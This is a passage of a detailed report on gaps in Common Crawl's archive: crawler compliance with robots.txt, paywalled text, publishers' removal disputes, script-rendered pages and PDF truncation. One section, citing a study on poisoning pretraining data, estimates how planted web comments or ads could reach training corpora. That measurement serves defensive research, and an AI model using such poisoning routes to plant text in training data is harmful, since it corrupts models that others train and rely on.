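The training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic completely obeyed the full ban. Bytespider, whose operator had not promised to respect robots.txt, ignored it almost completely. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier, smaller test in which six of the seven AI crawlers that visited had promised to obey and did. The exception was Bytespider.

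Their main conclusion is that crawlers are less likely to comply with stricter rules. The average score fell from 0.62 for the delay to 0.31 for the single directory and 0.26 for the full ban. But these scores aren't really comparable, because a crawler that visits rarely will leave 30 seconds between requests without reading the file, and a crawler that came only once got a perfect score. Many crawlers met the delay before the rule existed. The pattern also doesn't hold for the category that includes GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which scored 0.56 for the delay and 0.77 for the full ban.

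GPTBot's 0.31 in the middle column means that about 70% of its requests went outside the permitted directory, which is odd because it obeyed the stricter ban that followed. It may have been using an old copy of the file for part of the time. The sample is also small, with only 1,225 recorded visits to the university's 36 monitored sites in 40 days, so a short burst of disallowed requests could have lowered its score.

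Low scores don't prove that a company broke its promise either, because a server log records whatever name a visitor gives. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the disobedience to impostors using a respectable crawler's name. Apple promises to respect robots.txt, for example, but some of the requests under Applebot's name may not have come from Apple. The study could also understate obedience, because the researchers dropped any crawler that made fewer than five requests under any version of robots.txt. That would exclude a crawler that read the ban and stayed away for two weeks.

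In each of the two stricter tests, 15 of 47 crawlers never requested robots.txt. Among AI search crawlers and the fetchers that chatbots send on a user's behalf, fewer than 40% checked it at least once a week, so a new ban can take a long time to affect them.

The experiment covers one site at one university, and CCBot isn't among the 26 crawlers with individual scores. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts an August 2025 report by Cloudflare that the AI search company Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. Text that a crawler takes against the rules can reach the crawler's operator and its customers, but it enters Common Crawl's archive only if CCBot finds another copy.

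### Copies made before the ban

Pages that CCBot collected before a ban stay in the archive, and Southern notes that anyone can still download them. Corpus builders keep using the old snapshots because each has pages that later ones lack. Many builders use training datasets derived from Common Crawl instead of the archive itself. According to PPC Land, there are more than 50 of these datasets, including C4 and FineWeb, and people have downloaded them tens of millions of times. Deleting a page from Common Crawl's files would not delete it from any of those copies.

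When The New York Times sued OpenAI, it counted at least 16 million unique records from its own websites in Common Crawl. News publishers have since moved from blocking the crawler to demanding that Common Crawl delete the copies of their articles it already has.

### Articles behind a paywall

A paywall can run on the publisher's server or in the reader's browser. Some publishers' servers send only the opening paragraphs to anyone who hasn't logged in as a subscriber. CCBot never logs in, so it can't collect the rest of the article from those sites. Other publishers send everyone the whole article, with a script that covers the text unless the reader subscribes. CCBot stores the HTML without running the script, so it stores the whole article.

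Alex Reisner, a journalist at The Atlantic, estimated in November 2025 that Common Crawl's archive contained millions of articles from paywalled publications, including The Economist, the Wall Street Journal and The Atlantic itself. Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes him describing the crawler as "immune to some of the paywall mechanisms". Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), denying that the crawler, CCBot, goes behind paywalls, logs in to websites or uses any method designed to evade access restrictions.

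The two accounts are compatible on the mechanics. CCBot treats a newspaper's pages like any others, and the newspaper's server sends it the full text. The accounts differ on whether that text was ever "behind" anything. Publishers who use the script benefit because search engines can index the complete article, and they could withhold the text at the server if they were willing to give up that indexing. But they set this up for search engines, which send readers back to them, and few could have expected the hidden text to be used to train language models.

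Longpre and colleagues found paywalls on many of the largest domains, but those sites' articles may still be in the training data, which matters for estimates of missing text.

### The dispute over removal

The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove articles in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rightholders, made a similar request a year later. In December 2024 Common Crawl's attorney told the alliance that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". Other publishers heard figures of 50, 70 and then 80%. But Reisner found many of the articles still in the archive and no content file that appeared to have changed since 2016. Skrenta told him that the file format was meant "to be immutable".

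The search tool on Common Crawl's website returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contain articles from the site. Reisner found more than 1,000 other domains with similarly wrong results. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded that its articles were gone.

Skrenta rejects the accusation that Common Crawl lied to publishers. He argues that editing WARC files after publication would break their integrity, and that archivists everywhere do not edit them. After a removal request, Common Crawl keeps the addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public tools and indexes. He writes that nobody ever claimed removal was instantaneous or complete.

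This concedes the main factual point, since the old articles are still in files that anyone can download. It is also hard to reconcile with another part of the reply, where Skrenta attributes "no captures" to the way indexes are generated. If Common Crawl hides addresses from its indexes when a publisher complains, a search that finds nothing is the intended result. The percentages might have referred to hidden addresses, but the attorney wrote of removing content "from the data archive". Skrenta didn't tell Reisner where the figures came from. None of this shows that anyone meant to deceive, but a publisher who read those messages would reasonably have believed that deletion was under way.

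Common Crawl could delete the disputed pages, even though its archives are immutable, by publishing replacement files without them and rebuilding its indexes. It reserves the right in its terms of use to remove any crawled content at any time. But deletion would be expensive for a small organisation with petabytes of data, and it would harm researchers who need a snapshot to stay the same so that others can repeat their work.

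Seven weeks before Reisner's article, Common Crawl (2025) launched an opt-out registry, a public list of every legal request it had received to leave a site out. Common Crawl says the registry is meant to alert users of the archive who don't know about these requests. Corpus builders don't have to apply the list, but they can apply it to snapshots of any age, which makes it more useful than a new robots.txt rule for material that CCBot has already collected.

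The trade group News/Media Alliance considers this far too weak. In a letter of 29 April 2026, it asked Common Crawl to remove articles on request, prohibit AI uses of the archive in its terms and warn users that training on text from registered sites would breach those terms, according to its *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*. The group also asked for 20 more publishers to be registered, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). Some of its members had been waiting more than two and a half years for a result.

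PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl the AI training data backdoor* (2026) describes two further complaints. Common Crawl's terms require users to cover its legal costs if their AI work leads to claims, and the alliance takes this as a tacit admission that such work is unlawful. That inference is weak, because organisations often ask for such protection even against claims they expect to defeat. The second complaint, about donations, has more substance. By the alliance's reading of the tax filings, over 60% of donations in 2024 came from donors with close ties to AI companies or data brokers. Skrenta had described AI companies' donations as a small fraction of operating needs. The two statements don't flatly contradict each other, because donations and operating needs are different totals and the alliance's group of donors is broader than AI companies. Skrenta adds that no donor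 controls what Common Crawl collects or removes.

Digital Content Next then sent Common Crawl a cease and desist letter in June 2026. The group's members include the Associated Press, the New York Times, Bloomberg and NPR, according to Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the group wants Common Crawl to stop collecting its members' protected articles and to delete the ones it has. The group's lawyers were also examining whether Common Crawl's assurances to publishers amounted to misrepresentation. They wrote that Common Crawl had in some cases confirmed that it was complying and then, after long delays, cited the cost of overcoming technical problems.

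The group argues more broadly that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so Common Crawl should have asked before it copied anything. Common Crawl could hardly continue in its present form if it accepted this, since nobody can ask the owners of 34 million domains for permission every month. Its defenders can point to more than 10,000 research papers that cite the archive, many of them unrelated to AI. American courts haven't settled whether giving away copies for such mixed purposes is fair use.

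Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. In *Q2 2026 Update*, posted to Common Crawl's mailing list that month, Skrenta (2026) wrote that the organisation was still developing the registry and was contributing to the IETF's work on preference signals. Both the registry and the signals leave it to owners to opt out. No lawsuit against Common Crawl appears to have followed by early December 2026. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers have instead accused the search company Brave of acting as a "dealer" in scraped news that AI companies buy for training. Brave allegedly sells the text, while Common Crawl's archive is free, but both disputes are with a supplier of text rather than a company that trains models.

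### Permission and capture

A site's current robots.txt therefore doesn't reveal whether Common Crawl has its text. All four combinations occur:

| | In the archive | Not in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| **CCBot permitted** | A repair thread that the forum's server sends in full | A page on a Newfold Digital server that refuses CCBot |
| **CCBot forbidden** | A news article that CCBot fetched in 2019, before the publisher banned it | A thread that a member started after the forum banned CCBot |

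## Pages that need JavaScript to show their text

CCBot can be allowed to fetch a page, and the server can accept the request, but the crawler can still miss the text because some servers leave it out of their response and a script loads it afterwards. Visitors rarely notice, because the posts on a knitting forum, for example, look the same whether they came with the page or a script loaded them a moment later.

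### Where a site assembles its pages

In server-side rendering, the server writes the text into the HTML before sending it, either at each request or ahead of time. In client-side rendering, the server sends a nearly empty page whose script requests the text from the site's database and inserts it.

Many sites combine static and dynamic content. Static components are the same at every visit, while dynamic ones retrieve their content during rendering (Huang and Lam, 2025, *PRITES*). A shop may send the product description in the HTML and load the price by script. A static fetch can't collect such a price because it isn't in the page's source yet when the server replies (Kositsyna and Lloret-Gazo, 2026, *Web Price Extraction*).

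Some sites send the full text of the first page a visitor opens and use scripts only for later clicks. A crawler requests every address separately, so it gets a complete page each time. Other sites prepare complete pages for the search crawlers they recognise and send everyone else a version that is empty until scripts run, so Googlebot may receive an article that CCBot doesn't.

### Three responses for one article

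Suppose the forum publishes a short repair guide. With server-side rendering, the response might be:

```
<title>Freeing a jammed carriage</title>
<article>
  <h1>Freeing a jammed carriage</h1>
  <p>Take out the sponge bar before you pull the carriage.</p>
</article>
```

With client-side rendering, it might be:

```
<title>Freeing a jammed carriage</title>
<div id="app"></div>
<script src="/app.js"></script>
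```

A static fetch stores each response as it arrived, so a corpus builder gets the whole guide from the first but only the title, an empty container and the address of a script from the second. The advice about the sponge bar isn't in the archive, and CCBot doesn't store the script either. In *commoncrawl vs archive.org etc* (2019), a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, the engineer Sebastian Nagel explained that the organisation archives only the HTML, without the images, style sheets and scripts that a page depends on. The archive alone is therefore not enough to render the page reliably later.

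A third kind of response is easy to mistake for the second:

```
<title>Freeing a jammed carriage</title>
<div id="app"></div>
<script type="application/json">
  {"body": "Take out the sponge bar before you pull the carriage."}
</script>
<script src="/app.js"></script>
```

Here the container is still empty, but the page includes the text as data inside a script tag, which the page's code would copy into the container. A static fetch saves that text with the rest of the page. Extraction tools commonly discard everything inside script tags, because most of it is code, so the guide may still never reach a corpus.

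In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested this with the user-triggered fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They hid five unguessable codes in each test page and asked the services to report them. All three returned every code from ordinary HTML. None returned a code from an embedded data block or from JSON-LD, a format sites use to describe their pages to search engines, although the codes were readable in the page source. The researchers infer that the services remove script tags before the model receives the page. About 40% of the popular homepages checked in the study contain JSON-LD.

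These fetchers don't collect training text, but a corpus builder whose tool strips the same tags would lose the same words. Recovering them takes much less work than recovering the text of a truly empty page, because a builder who suspects embedded data can read it from the WARC file without visiting the site again.

### What goes missing around an intact article

A crawl can capture a page's main article but miss other text, such as comments that services like Disqus load by script. Not all comments are lost this way. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found signs of WordPress on 85.2% of the comment-bearing pages they examined in Common Crawl, and readers' comments were generally present in the static HTML. They searched static pages, so they would have missed any comment section that loads only by script.

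Whether a crawl captures all of a long thread depends on how the forum divides it. If the forum uses numbered pages, each page has its own address and CCBot can fetch it. If the forum sends twenty replies and a "load more" button, a static fetch stores only those twenty and would miss, for example, a fix posted in the thirty-eighth reply.

A static fetch collects the text behind a tab if that text is in the HTML from the start and a style sheet hides it until the visitor clicks. If the click makes a script request the text, a static fetch misses it, and so does a browser that only opens the page. The same problem occurs on sites that load more text as the reader scrolls. *The Silent Spill* (2026), which searched web pages for leaked personal data, expanded the browser's window to the full height of each page to load such text.

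Links that a script adds are missing too, so if a script fills in the forum's list of threads, CCBot has no thread links to follow. A sitemap can make up for this, since CCBot reads any sitemap listed in robots.txt. But a sitemap doesn't help if the site puts each thread's number after a # sign, as some script-driven sites do. Browsers and crawlers don't send that part of an address to the server, so the server receives the same address for every thread.

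A site's reliance on scripts may not explain why its pages are missing from a crawl. In *Incomplete crawl of a specific website?*, Allison (2020) asked Common Crawl's mailing list why the archive held so few pages from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a site so dependent on scripts that Allison had needed a browser to crawl it properly. The December 2019 snapshot had about 128,000 addresses from the site, while Google estimated 1.2 million. Another member replied that scripts might contribute but were unlikely to be the main cause, and Nagel pointed to the limit on pages per domain. Nobody in the thread compared static and rendered copies of the site. An empty capture is better evidence of a rendering problem than a missing address, because CCBot may not have selected the missing address.

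### Fetching the same pages both ways

Shuyang Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University made the most direct comparison for *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*. Over three days in October 2026, Zhang requested 7,293 pages with two programs. One made a static fetch. The other opened the page in Chromium, the browser on which Chrome is based, waited up to eight seconds for network activity to stop, and saved the visible text. The pages came from six groups:

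| Group | Sites | Pages | Successful static replies without usable content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources cited in ExpertQA | 3,383 | 4,795 | 23.2% |
| Top 10,000 sites | 400 | 631 | 26.3% |
| Sites ranked 10,001–100,000 | 400 | 622 | 20.9% |
| Sites ranked 100,001–1,000,000 | 300 | 464 | 16.4% |
| Top 10,000 sites that offer Markdown | 107 | 186 | 17.1% |
| Pages listed in llms.txt files | 300 | 595 | 9.8% |

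ExpertQA is a collection of experts' questions with AI-written answers and their sources. Markdown is a simple text format that some sites send to programs that ask for it. An llms.txt file lists a site's chosen pages for language models. For the ranked sites, Zhang took the homepage and one random link from it. The last column covers replies with status code 200 and includes bot challenges, error pages and other failures as well as missing scripts.

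Zhang calculated each page's retention, the share of the rendered page's sentences and numerical facts that also appear in the static text. If the static copy has 38 of the rendered page's 40 sentences and 8 of its 10 numerical facts, retention is the average of 95% and 80%, or 0.875. Median retention was 0.985 among the 3,307 pages where both programs got content, so a static fetch that works usually gets nearly everything. But 17.3% of these pages lost more than a tenth of their sentences and facts, and 2.3% lost more than half.

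The median provides little information about comments and long threads because Zhang's procedure involved no clicking or scrolling. Text that appears only after a click or scroll was missing from both copies, so its absence didn't lower the score.

Complete failures were more common than large partial losses. Among pages whose rendered version had its main content, 11.4% had an unusable static reply. Most of these were shells (pages with a menu and footer but no article), challenges that only the static program received, or pages with retention below 0.5. The share that failed only for lack of JavaScript is therefore smaller than 11.4%.

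For 6.5% of pages with a usable static copy, however, the rendered copy was unusable, usually because rendering failed or returned no text, or because the browser got a block page, a shell or a cookie notice covering the content. A crawler that switched entirely to rendering would therefore lose some pages it now collects. Rendering also recovered the main content for only 75% of the static shells.

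A language model assigned the labels behind these percentages, and it labeled somewhat too many pages unusable. In the part of the sample Zhang set aside for testing, it labeled 25.5% of successful static replies unusable, but a second model's review of selected pages lowered the estimate to 20.0%. The rendered copies used as references were also imperfect. When Zhang opened a random set of pages in an ordinary browser, 3 of 47 showed content that the automated browser had missed.

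Two-thirds of the pages in the sample are sources that AI systems cited, and many of those come from a few big publishers, so the sample doesn't represent the web as a whole. Four document and scholarly hosts accounted for 67% of the challenge and block pages among the cited sources. Nearly all of the 34 million domains in a Common Crawl snapshot rank below the top million, if they rank at all. The unusable share fell from the most popular sites in the sample to the least popular, which suggests that 11.4% is too high for small sites, but Zhang didn't test any sites ranked below those. Both programs also identified themselves as desktop Chrome and ran from one location, so CCBot might receive more or fewer challenges.

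Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a commercial survey of 11,100 landing pages, gives a similar picture. Zyte classifies 40.6% of the sites as requiring JavaScript. On nearly a third of those sites the scripts were cosmetic, while 29% of them, or about 12% of all the sites, depended on scripts for everything. Zyte sells web scraping services, so it has an interest in showing that scraping is hard.

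Without scripts, the median loss of content was 76% for real estate, restaurant and travel sites, and 31% for mass media. Government, religious and software sites needed scripts less often than most. The missing text therefore probably includes disproportionately many listings, menus and prices, although front pages are weak evidence about the articles or threads behind them.

Nobody appears to have counted the shells in Common Crawl. Text length would give a rough estimate, since a minimum length alone caught 88% of the shells in Zhang's reviewed sample, but it would also catch login pages and complete but short pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) drops captures with fewer than 500 characters of main text before estimating how much of Common Crawl is AI-written. Its estimate of about 24% of pages in August 2026 therefore leaves out most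 sites that depend entirely on scripts.

### The cost of rendering a snapshot

The median static fetch in Zhang's experiment took 1.6 seconds and the median rendered fetch 19.7 seconds, about twelve times as long. The snapshot in Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) has 2.16 billion pages. Fetched one after another at those speeds, they would take:

- static: 2.16 billion × 1.6 seconds = 3.46 billion seconds, or about 110 years
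- rendered: 2.16 billion × 19.7 seconds = 42.6 billion seconds, or about 1,350 years

To finish in the 14 days that the May crawl took, Common Crawl would need to run about 2,900 static fetches at once, or load about 35,000 pages at once in browsers. The difference in computing power could be even larger, because a static fetch spends most of its time waiting for a server, while a browser also has to build the page and run its scripts, which Kositsyna and Lloret-Gazo identify as the most resource-intensive step.

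Strictly, a total depends on the mean time per page rather than the median. Zhang gives means for 920 pages that returned a successful static reply, under three policies:

| Policy | Pages with usable content | Mean time per page | 2.16 billion pages in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never render | 74.3% | 2.5 seconds | 170 years |
| Render only suspicious pages | 81.4% | 5.8 seconds | 400 years |
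| Render every page | 80.3% | 20.6 seconds | 1,410 years |

The middle policy first fetches each page statically. It then opens the page in a browser if the static copy has fewer than 930 characters of text, redirects to the site's front page, or resembles the site's reply to a made-up address. This sent about a fifth of the pages to the browser. The policy obtained slightly more usable content than rendering every page because it kept the good static copies of pages that failed in the browser. It also accepted bad static copies of 7.8% of all pages.

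Rendering time depends on how long the crawler waits for each page. *Silent Spill* allowed five seconds, and found less than 2% more leaks when it tested a ten-second wait on 10,000 random addresses. At five seconds each, rendering 2.16 billion pages one at a time would take about 340 years, not counting the time to start loading each page. A crawler that collects prose might need a different limit from one that searches for leaked data.

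Rendering a page may require dozens of further requests for scripts and data, and CCBot normally waits a few seconds between requests to the same site. If a page needed thirty files from the forum's own server and CCBot waited three seconds before each, loading it would take a minute and a half. CCBot would also have to obey robots.txt for those requests. If the owner allowed /threads/ but disallowed /api/, where the scripts get the replies, the archived threads would still be empty.

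### Which crawlers run scripts

The broadest evidence on training crawlers dates from December 2024, when the hosting company Vercel published *The rise of the AI crawler*. Vercel and its partner MERJ studied requests on Vercel's network and on two job sites. Chen and colleagues provide newer evidence on the fetchers that retrieve pages to answer users' questions.

| Crawler or fetcher | Runs scripts | Date of evidence |
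|---|---|---|
| CCBot | No | July 2026 |
| Googlebot | Yes | December 2024 |
| Applebot | Yes | December 2024 |
| GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI) | No | December 2024 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | No | December 2024 |
| meta-externalagent (Meta) | No | December 2024 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | December 2024 |
| PerplexityBot | No | December 2024 |
| ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and xAI's fetcher | No | November 2026 |

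The date for CCBot comes from Graf and colleagues, who describe Common Crawl's archive as HTML from before any script runs.

Site owners can wrongly conclude from server logs that a crawler renders pages. On the documentation site for Next.js, Vercel's web framework, JavaScript files made up 11.5% of the requests from OpenAI's crawlers and 23.8% of those from Anthropic's. Vercel found that the crawlers downloaded these files without running them, perhaps to train models on code. xAI's fetcher uses the name of an ordinary browser, but it never requested the script file referenced in Chen and colleagues' test page.

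OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed their training crawlers since 2024. The newer results for ChatGPT-User and Claude-User don't show whether they did, because those programs fetch pages while someone waits, which is a reason to skip running JavaScript that doesn't apply to a training crawler. Vercel also thought that crawlers that don't render pages might still pick up embedded data. Chen and colleagues found that the three user-triggered fetchers did not, but a training pipeline could process the stored HTML differently.

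Google is unusual among the big AI companies because Gemini, according to Vercel, relies on Googlebot's infrastructure and so has access to rendered pages. If the knitting forum used client-side rendering and allowed all crawlers, Google would have the forty replies, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have only the menu. Vercel's data can't show whether Google trains on the rendered copy.

### What rendering lets in

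A browser runs all of a page's scripts, including those that load advertisements. If a crawler uses a browser, advertisers, or anyone posing as one, might be able to place text in a training corpus by buying space on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues examined this possibility by comparing a static crawl with a rendered one. They used pages from Common Crawl for the static crawl. For the rendered crawl, they fetched 10,000 of those pages again with a browser that ran scripts, paused for the automatic auctions that fill advertising slots, and scrolled down to trigger the slots that load late.

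The static pages had more than a million advertising slots, of which 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement. Most slots filled up in the browser, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another site, which a browser keeps separate from the surrounding page. Only 5.6% put text into the page itself, and none of that text came from an advertiser. About two-thirds of it was topic suggestions that Google displays when no advertisement fills the slot, and the rest was leaked code. Rendering therefore added about 2,300 pieces of useless text across 10,000 pages but gave advertisers no way to put text into training data. These figures exclude sponsored articles and advertisements that a publisher's own server inserts, which can appear in static HTML.

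Disqus displays its comments in a frame, so a crawler that runs JavaScript would still miss them if it saved only the main page.

Someone who wants to plant text has a better chance with comments, which don't require a rendering crawler. When Graf and colleagues posted a comment on a test WordPress site they had set up, it appeared identically in the static and rendered HTML. They estimate that 3.4% of pages have comments, that 71.9% of planted comments would survive text extraction, and that 5.5% of the pages carrying those would pass the filters of one open corpus. Together, these estimates imply that planted comments could reach training data on about 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages. This is an upper limit for an attacker who tries every page with comments, and it assumes that no site blocks the posts. Rendering might raise the figure by adding comments that load by script, but the researchers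 didn't measure this effect.

Rendering can also remove text. If a newspaper's paywall is only a script that covers the article, CCBot gets the full text. A rendering crawler would run that script, and if it saved only the visible text, it would keep the subscription notice instead of the article.

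## Size limits and cut-off documents

Common Crawl keeps only the first 5 MiB (1 MiB is 1,048,576 bytes) of each file its crawler, CCBot, downloads. The limit rarely affects ordinary web pages, but it ruins many PDFs. If a member of the knitting forum uploads a 300-page service manual as a 12 MB PDF, Common Crawl will keep less than half of the file, and a corpus builder will probably get no text from that part.

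### Why the crawler has a limit

Some addresses never stop sending data. Common Crawl's *Content is truncated* gives the example of a radio stream, which a crawler without a limit would keep recording.

Sebastian Nagel gave other reasons for the low limit in *Archiving enriched common crawl data?* (Allison, 2022), a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list. The crawler keeps many connections open at once and has to buffer what each server sends. More importantly, a low limit lets Common Crawl ignore file sizes when deciding how many pages to take from each domain. With a limit of 1 MiB, a domain allowed 2,000 pages can add at most 2 GiB to a snapshot. Tim Allison, who had been collecting PDFs from the archive, had suggested a special crawl with a limit of 1 GB per file. Under that limit, the same domain could add about 2 TiB, at a time when the WARC files of a whole snapshot took up less than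 100 TiB.

The limit used to be lower. *Data truncated at ~5MB in the arc files???* describes a 680,215-byte PDF that was cut off at 524,276 bytes in a 2012 archive file, which suggests a limit of half a MiB (the title's figure is ten times too high). By 2014 the limit was 1 MiB.

In 2019, Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh asked Common Crawl to raise its 1 MB limit to 4 MB. He reported in *1 MB limit question/observation* (Thompson, 2019) that one archive file from 2018 contained 82 truncated PDFs. The higher limit would have kept 64 of them whole and increased the file's uncompressed size by only 2.9%. Nagel replied that the compressed size mattered instead. HTML shrinks to 10–20% of its original size, but PDFs only to about 90%, so those 64 PDFs would take up more than 100 MB, enough space for thousands of web pages. Common Crawl kept the limit because it thought most users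 wanted a broad collection of web pages.

It finally raised the limit to 5 MiB in March 2025. Vaughan (2025), in *March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, compared the results with February's crawl, which had almost the same number of pages:

| Files truncated | February 2025 (1 MiB) | March 2025 (5 MiB) |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | 2.2% | 0.04% |
| PDF | 25.7% | 6.8% |
| All types | 2.25% | 0.14% |

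In a snapshot of 2.7 billion pages, nearly all of them HTML, the number of truncated web pages would have fallen from about 60 million to about 1 million. The content grew by 13% and the compressed WARC files by 18%. The WARC files probably grew more because much of the added material was PDFs and other files that barely compress, as Nagel had warned.

The PDF Association's *HuggingFace echoes SafeDocs* (2026) credits a 2020 paper on collecting PDFs with triggering the change. But Thompson's request predates that paper, and Vaughan's announcement gives no reason for the change. The change did not affect earlier snapshots. All the snapshots in the original FineWeb predate it, so the old limit applied to their HTML.

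### Why a cut does more damage to a PDF

A program reads HTML from the top, so it can still read everything before the cut. A page may lose no prose if its scripts are at the end, but it may lose its whole article if it begins with megabytes of menus or embedded images, a risk that Google (2026) points out to site owners. Some pages carry their text as a block of data inside a script tag. If the cut falls inside that block, a standard parser will reject the data as incomplete, so even the part that the crawler stored is hard to use.

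A PDF is a collection of numbered objects, such as pages, fonts and pictures, which can appear in almost any order. A cross-reference table, normally near the end of the file, lists each object's position in bytes. A program that opens the service manual starts at the end to find this table, then uses it to locate the pages. Truncation removes the table. Some programs can rebuild it by scanning what remains for objects, but they can't recover objects beyond the cut. The program may therefore find the entry for page 12 but not the page's text.

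Linearized PDFs have the first page and a cross-reference table at the front so that a browser can display the page while the rest downloads. Nagel hoped that at least the first page could be recovered from truncated files of this kind. Thompson found none in his first sample, and later, much larger measurements were disappointing.

### How much text the old limit removed

Those measurements come from *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026). Luca Foppiano works for Common Crawl, whose policy the study evaluates, but the results are not very favorable to that policy.

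The study needed both the truncated files and their complete originals. A team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had assembled such a collection from Common Crawl's July and August 2021 snapshot (Wyatt, 2023, *New large-scale PDF corpus now publicly available*). The team took about 6 million PDFs directly from the archive and downloaded nearly 2 million truncated ones again from their original addresses. Removing duplicates left 7.9 million files, which contain 32.6 billion tokens. Tokens here are roughly words separated by spaces, not the units a language model uses.

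Foppiano defines three quantities:

- Exposure, E, is the share of the collection's text that belongs to truncated documents.
- Recovery, r, is the amount of text that a given program extracts from the truncated documents, divided by the amount it extracts from the same documents when they are whole.
- Loss is the share of the collection's text that someone using that program can't get from the archive. It equals E(1 − r).

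Suppose the knitting forum has three leaflets of 1,000 words each and a manual of 17,000 words, and only the manual exceeds the limit. Truncation affects 25% of the documents, but the exposure is 17,000 out of 20,000 words, or 85%. If a program extracts 1,700 words from the truncated manual, recovery is 10%, and the loss is 0.85 × 0.9, or 76.5%.

The real collection is lopsided in the same way. The 1 MiB limit truncated 23.06% of the documents, and these hold 63.08% of the text. Documents of more than 50 pages make up 5% of the files and 54% of the text, while the 46% of files with three pages or fewer hold 6% of the text. The page counts come from a different program than the word counts and show almost the same concentration, so a single faulty tool is unlikely to have produced the pattern.

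To measure recovery, Foppiano cut the complete files at 1 MiB again and ran two widely used programs on both versions. PyMuPDF recovered 11.4% of the text, and PDFium, the PDF engine in Chromium, recovered 1.4%. The losses are then:

- PyMuPDF: 0.6308 × (1 − 0.114) = 56%
- PDFium: 0.6308 × (1 − 0.014) = 62%

A slightly different way of counting words lowers the first figure to 55.3%, so Foppiano gives the range as 55–62%.

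PyMuPDF opened 98.9% of the truncated files because it rebuilds missing tables, but it got no text from 72.4% of them. PDFium could not open 96.7%. A corpus builder who counts the files that open without an error would therefore see almost no problem with PyMuPDF and an almost total failure with PDFium, even though both lose most of the text.

About 41% of the truncated files were linearized, and PyMuPDF recovered 1.1% of their text, compared with 18.5% for the rest. Optical character recognition (OCR), which reads words from an image of the page, can't recover the missing text. A program can draw only pages whose contents lie before the cut, and it could extract the embedded text from those pages without OCR.

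### What changed at 5 MiB

With a limit of 5 MiB, 5.94% of the documents in the same collection would be truncated, and the exposure would be 30.19%. The higher limit would thus save about half of the exposed text outright. PyMuPDF would recover 13.2% of the text in files that are still too long, and PDFium would recover 2.4%. By Foppiano's formula, roughly 26–29% of all the text would be lost, down from 55–62%.

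The 5 MiB figures are calculated from 2021 files, and nobody appears to have measured the exposure in a snapshot made since the change. The calculated result is close to the 6.8% of PDFs that Common Crawl found truncated in March 2025. If PDFs have grown since 2021, the exposure could be higher today.

The recovery figures are less complete than the exposure figures. They cover 1.2 million of the 1.8 million truncated documents, mainly because technical faults destroyed the results for ten of the 64 batches. The missing results probably matter little, because the batches were unrelated to the documents' subjects and recovery varied by only about a percentage point between batches. Foppiano also counted words without reading them, so some of the text PyMuPDF recovered could be garbled.

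Scans are a larger source of uncertainty because the word counts include only text embedded in the file. A scanned manual counts as having almost no words even if a person can read every page. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2026) describes a sample in which 83 of 232 truncated PDFs (36%) needed OCR, compared with 144 of 1,388 complete ones (10%). Counting the words in scans would therefore probably raise the share of text that truncation affects.

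All these percentages are for text in PDFs, which make up only about 0.6% of the files in recent snapshots. Until recently, most open corpora used only HTML, so they left out all of that text whether or not the crawler truncated it.

### Which documents are missing

The size limit mostly removes long documents and documents with many pictures. The median truncated file was 2.62 MB, compared with 190 KB for the others, and held far more text. File size is a poor measure of text length because images and fonts take up most of a typical PDF. A twenty-page illustrated brochure may exceed the limit while a 300-page thesis without pictures fits. In the 2021 collection, the 1 MiB limit discarded 81.6% of the bytes and exposed 63% of the text.

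Reports, theses and scholarly papers are probably lost most often, but Foppiano didn't sort the truncated files by genre. The closest evidence is the software that produced each PDF. Files made with TeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics and physics, are 1.7% of the collection's documents and 4.1% of its text, while PowerPoint files are 2.2% of documents but only 0.8% of text. Counting documents therefore understates how much of the text is scholarly writing. These shares cover all the PDFs, not just the truncated ones, so they don't show how much scholarly writing the size limit cut off.

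Hugging Face lists the sites that contributed most to its collection of PDFs, which draws on all of Common Crawl. Besides general file-hosting services, they include American regulators and state legislatures, the EU's law portal, Japanese ministries, scientific publishers and university repositories. One of the largest sources is a site with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records.

Some of this material reaches models by other routes. According to Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI gathered PDFs for its OLMo 3 models without using Common Crawl. Separate collections like this are much more likely to include a paper from a well-known repository than a drainage survey from a small town's website.

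### Fetching the originals again

A corpus builder can use the archive as a list of addresses and download the complete files from their original sites. To replace only the truncated files, the builder must first identify them. Common Crawl added a marker for truncated files to its indexes in November 2019, according to its *Missing content_truncated flag in URL indexes*. For earlier crawls, the usual test is whether a file is exactly 1,048,576 bytes long.

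The truncation markers in older WARC files are unreliable. In one file from 2015, Thompson found 27,224 records marked as too long, but only 72 had hit the size limit. Nagel traced most of the others to a crawler fault that marked a reply as truncated if the server hadn't announced its length.

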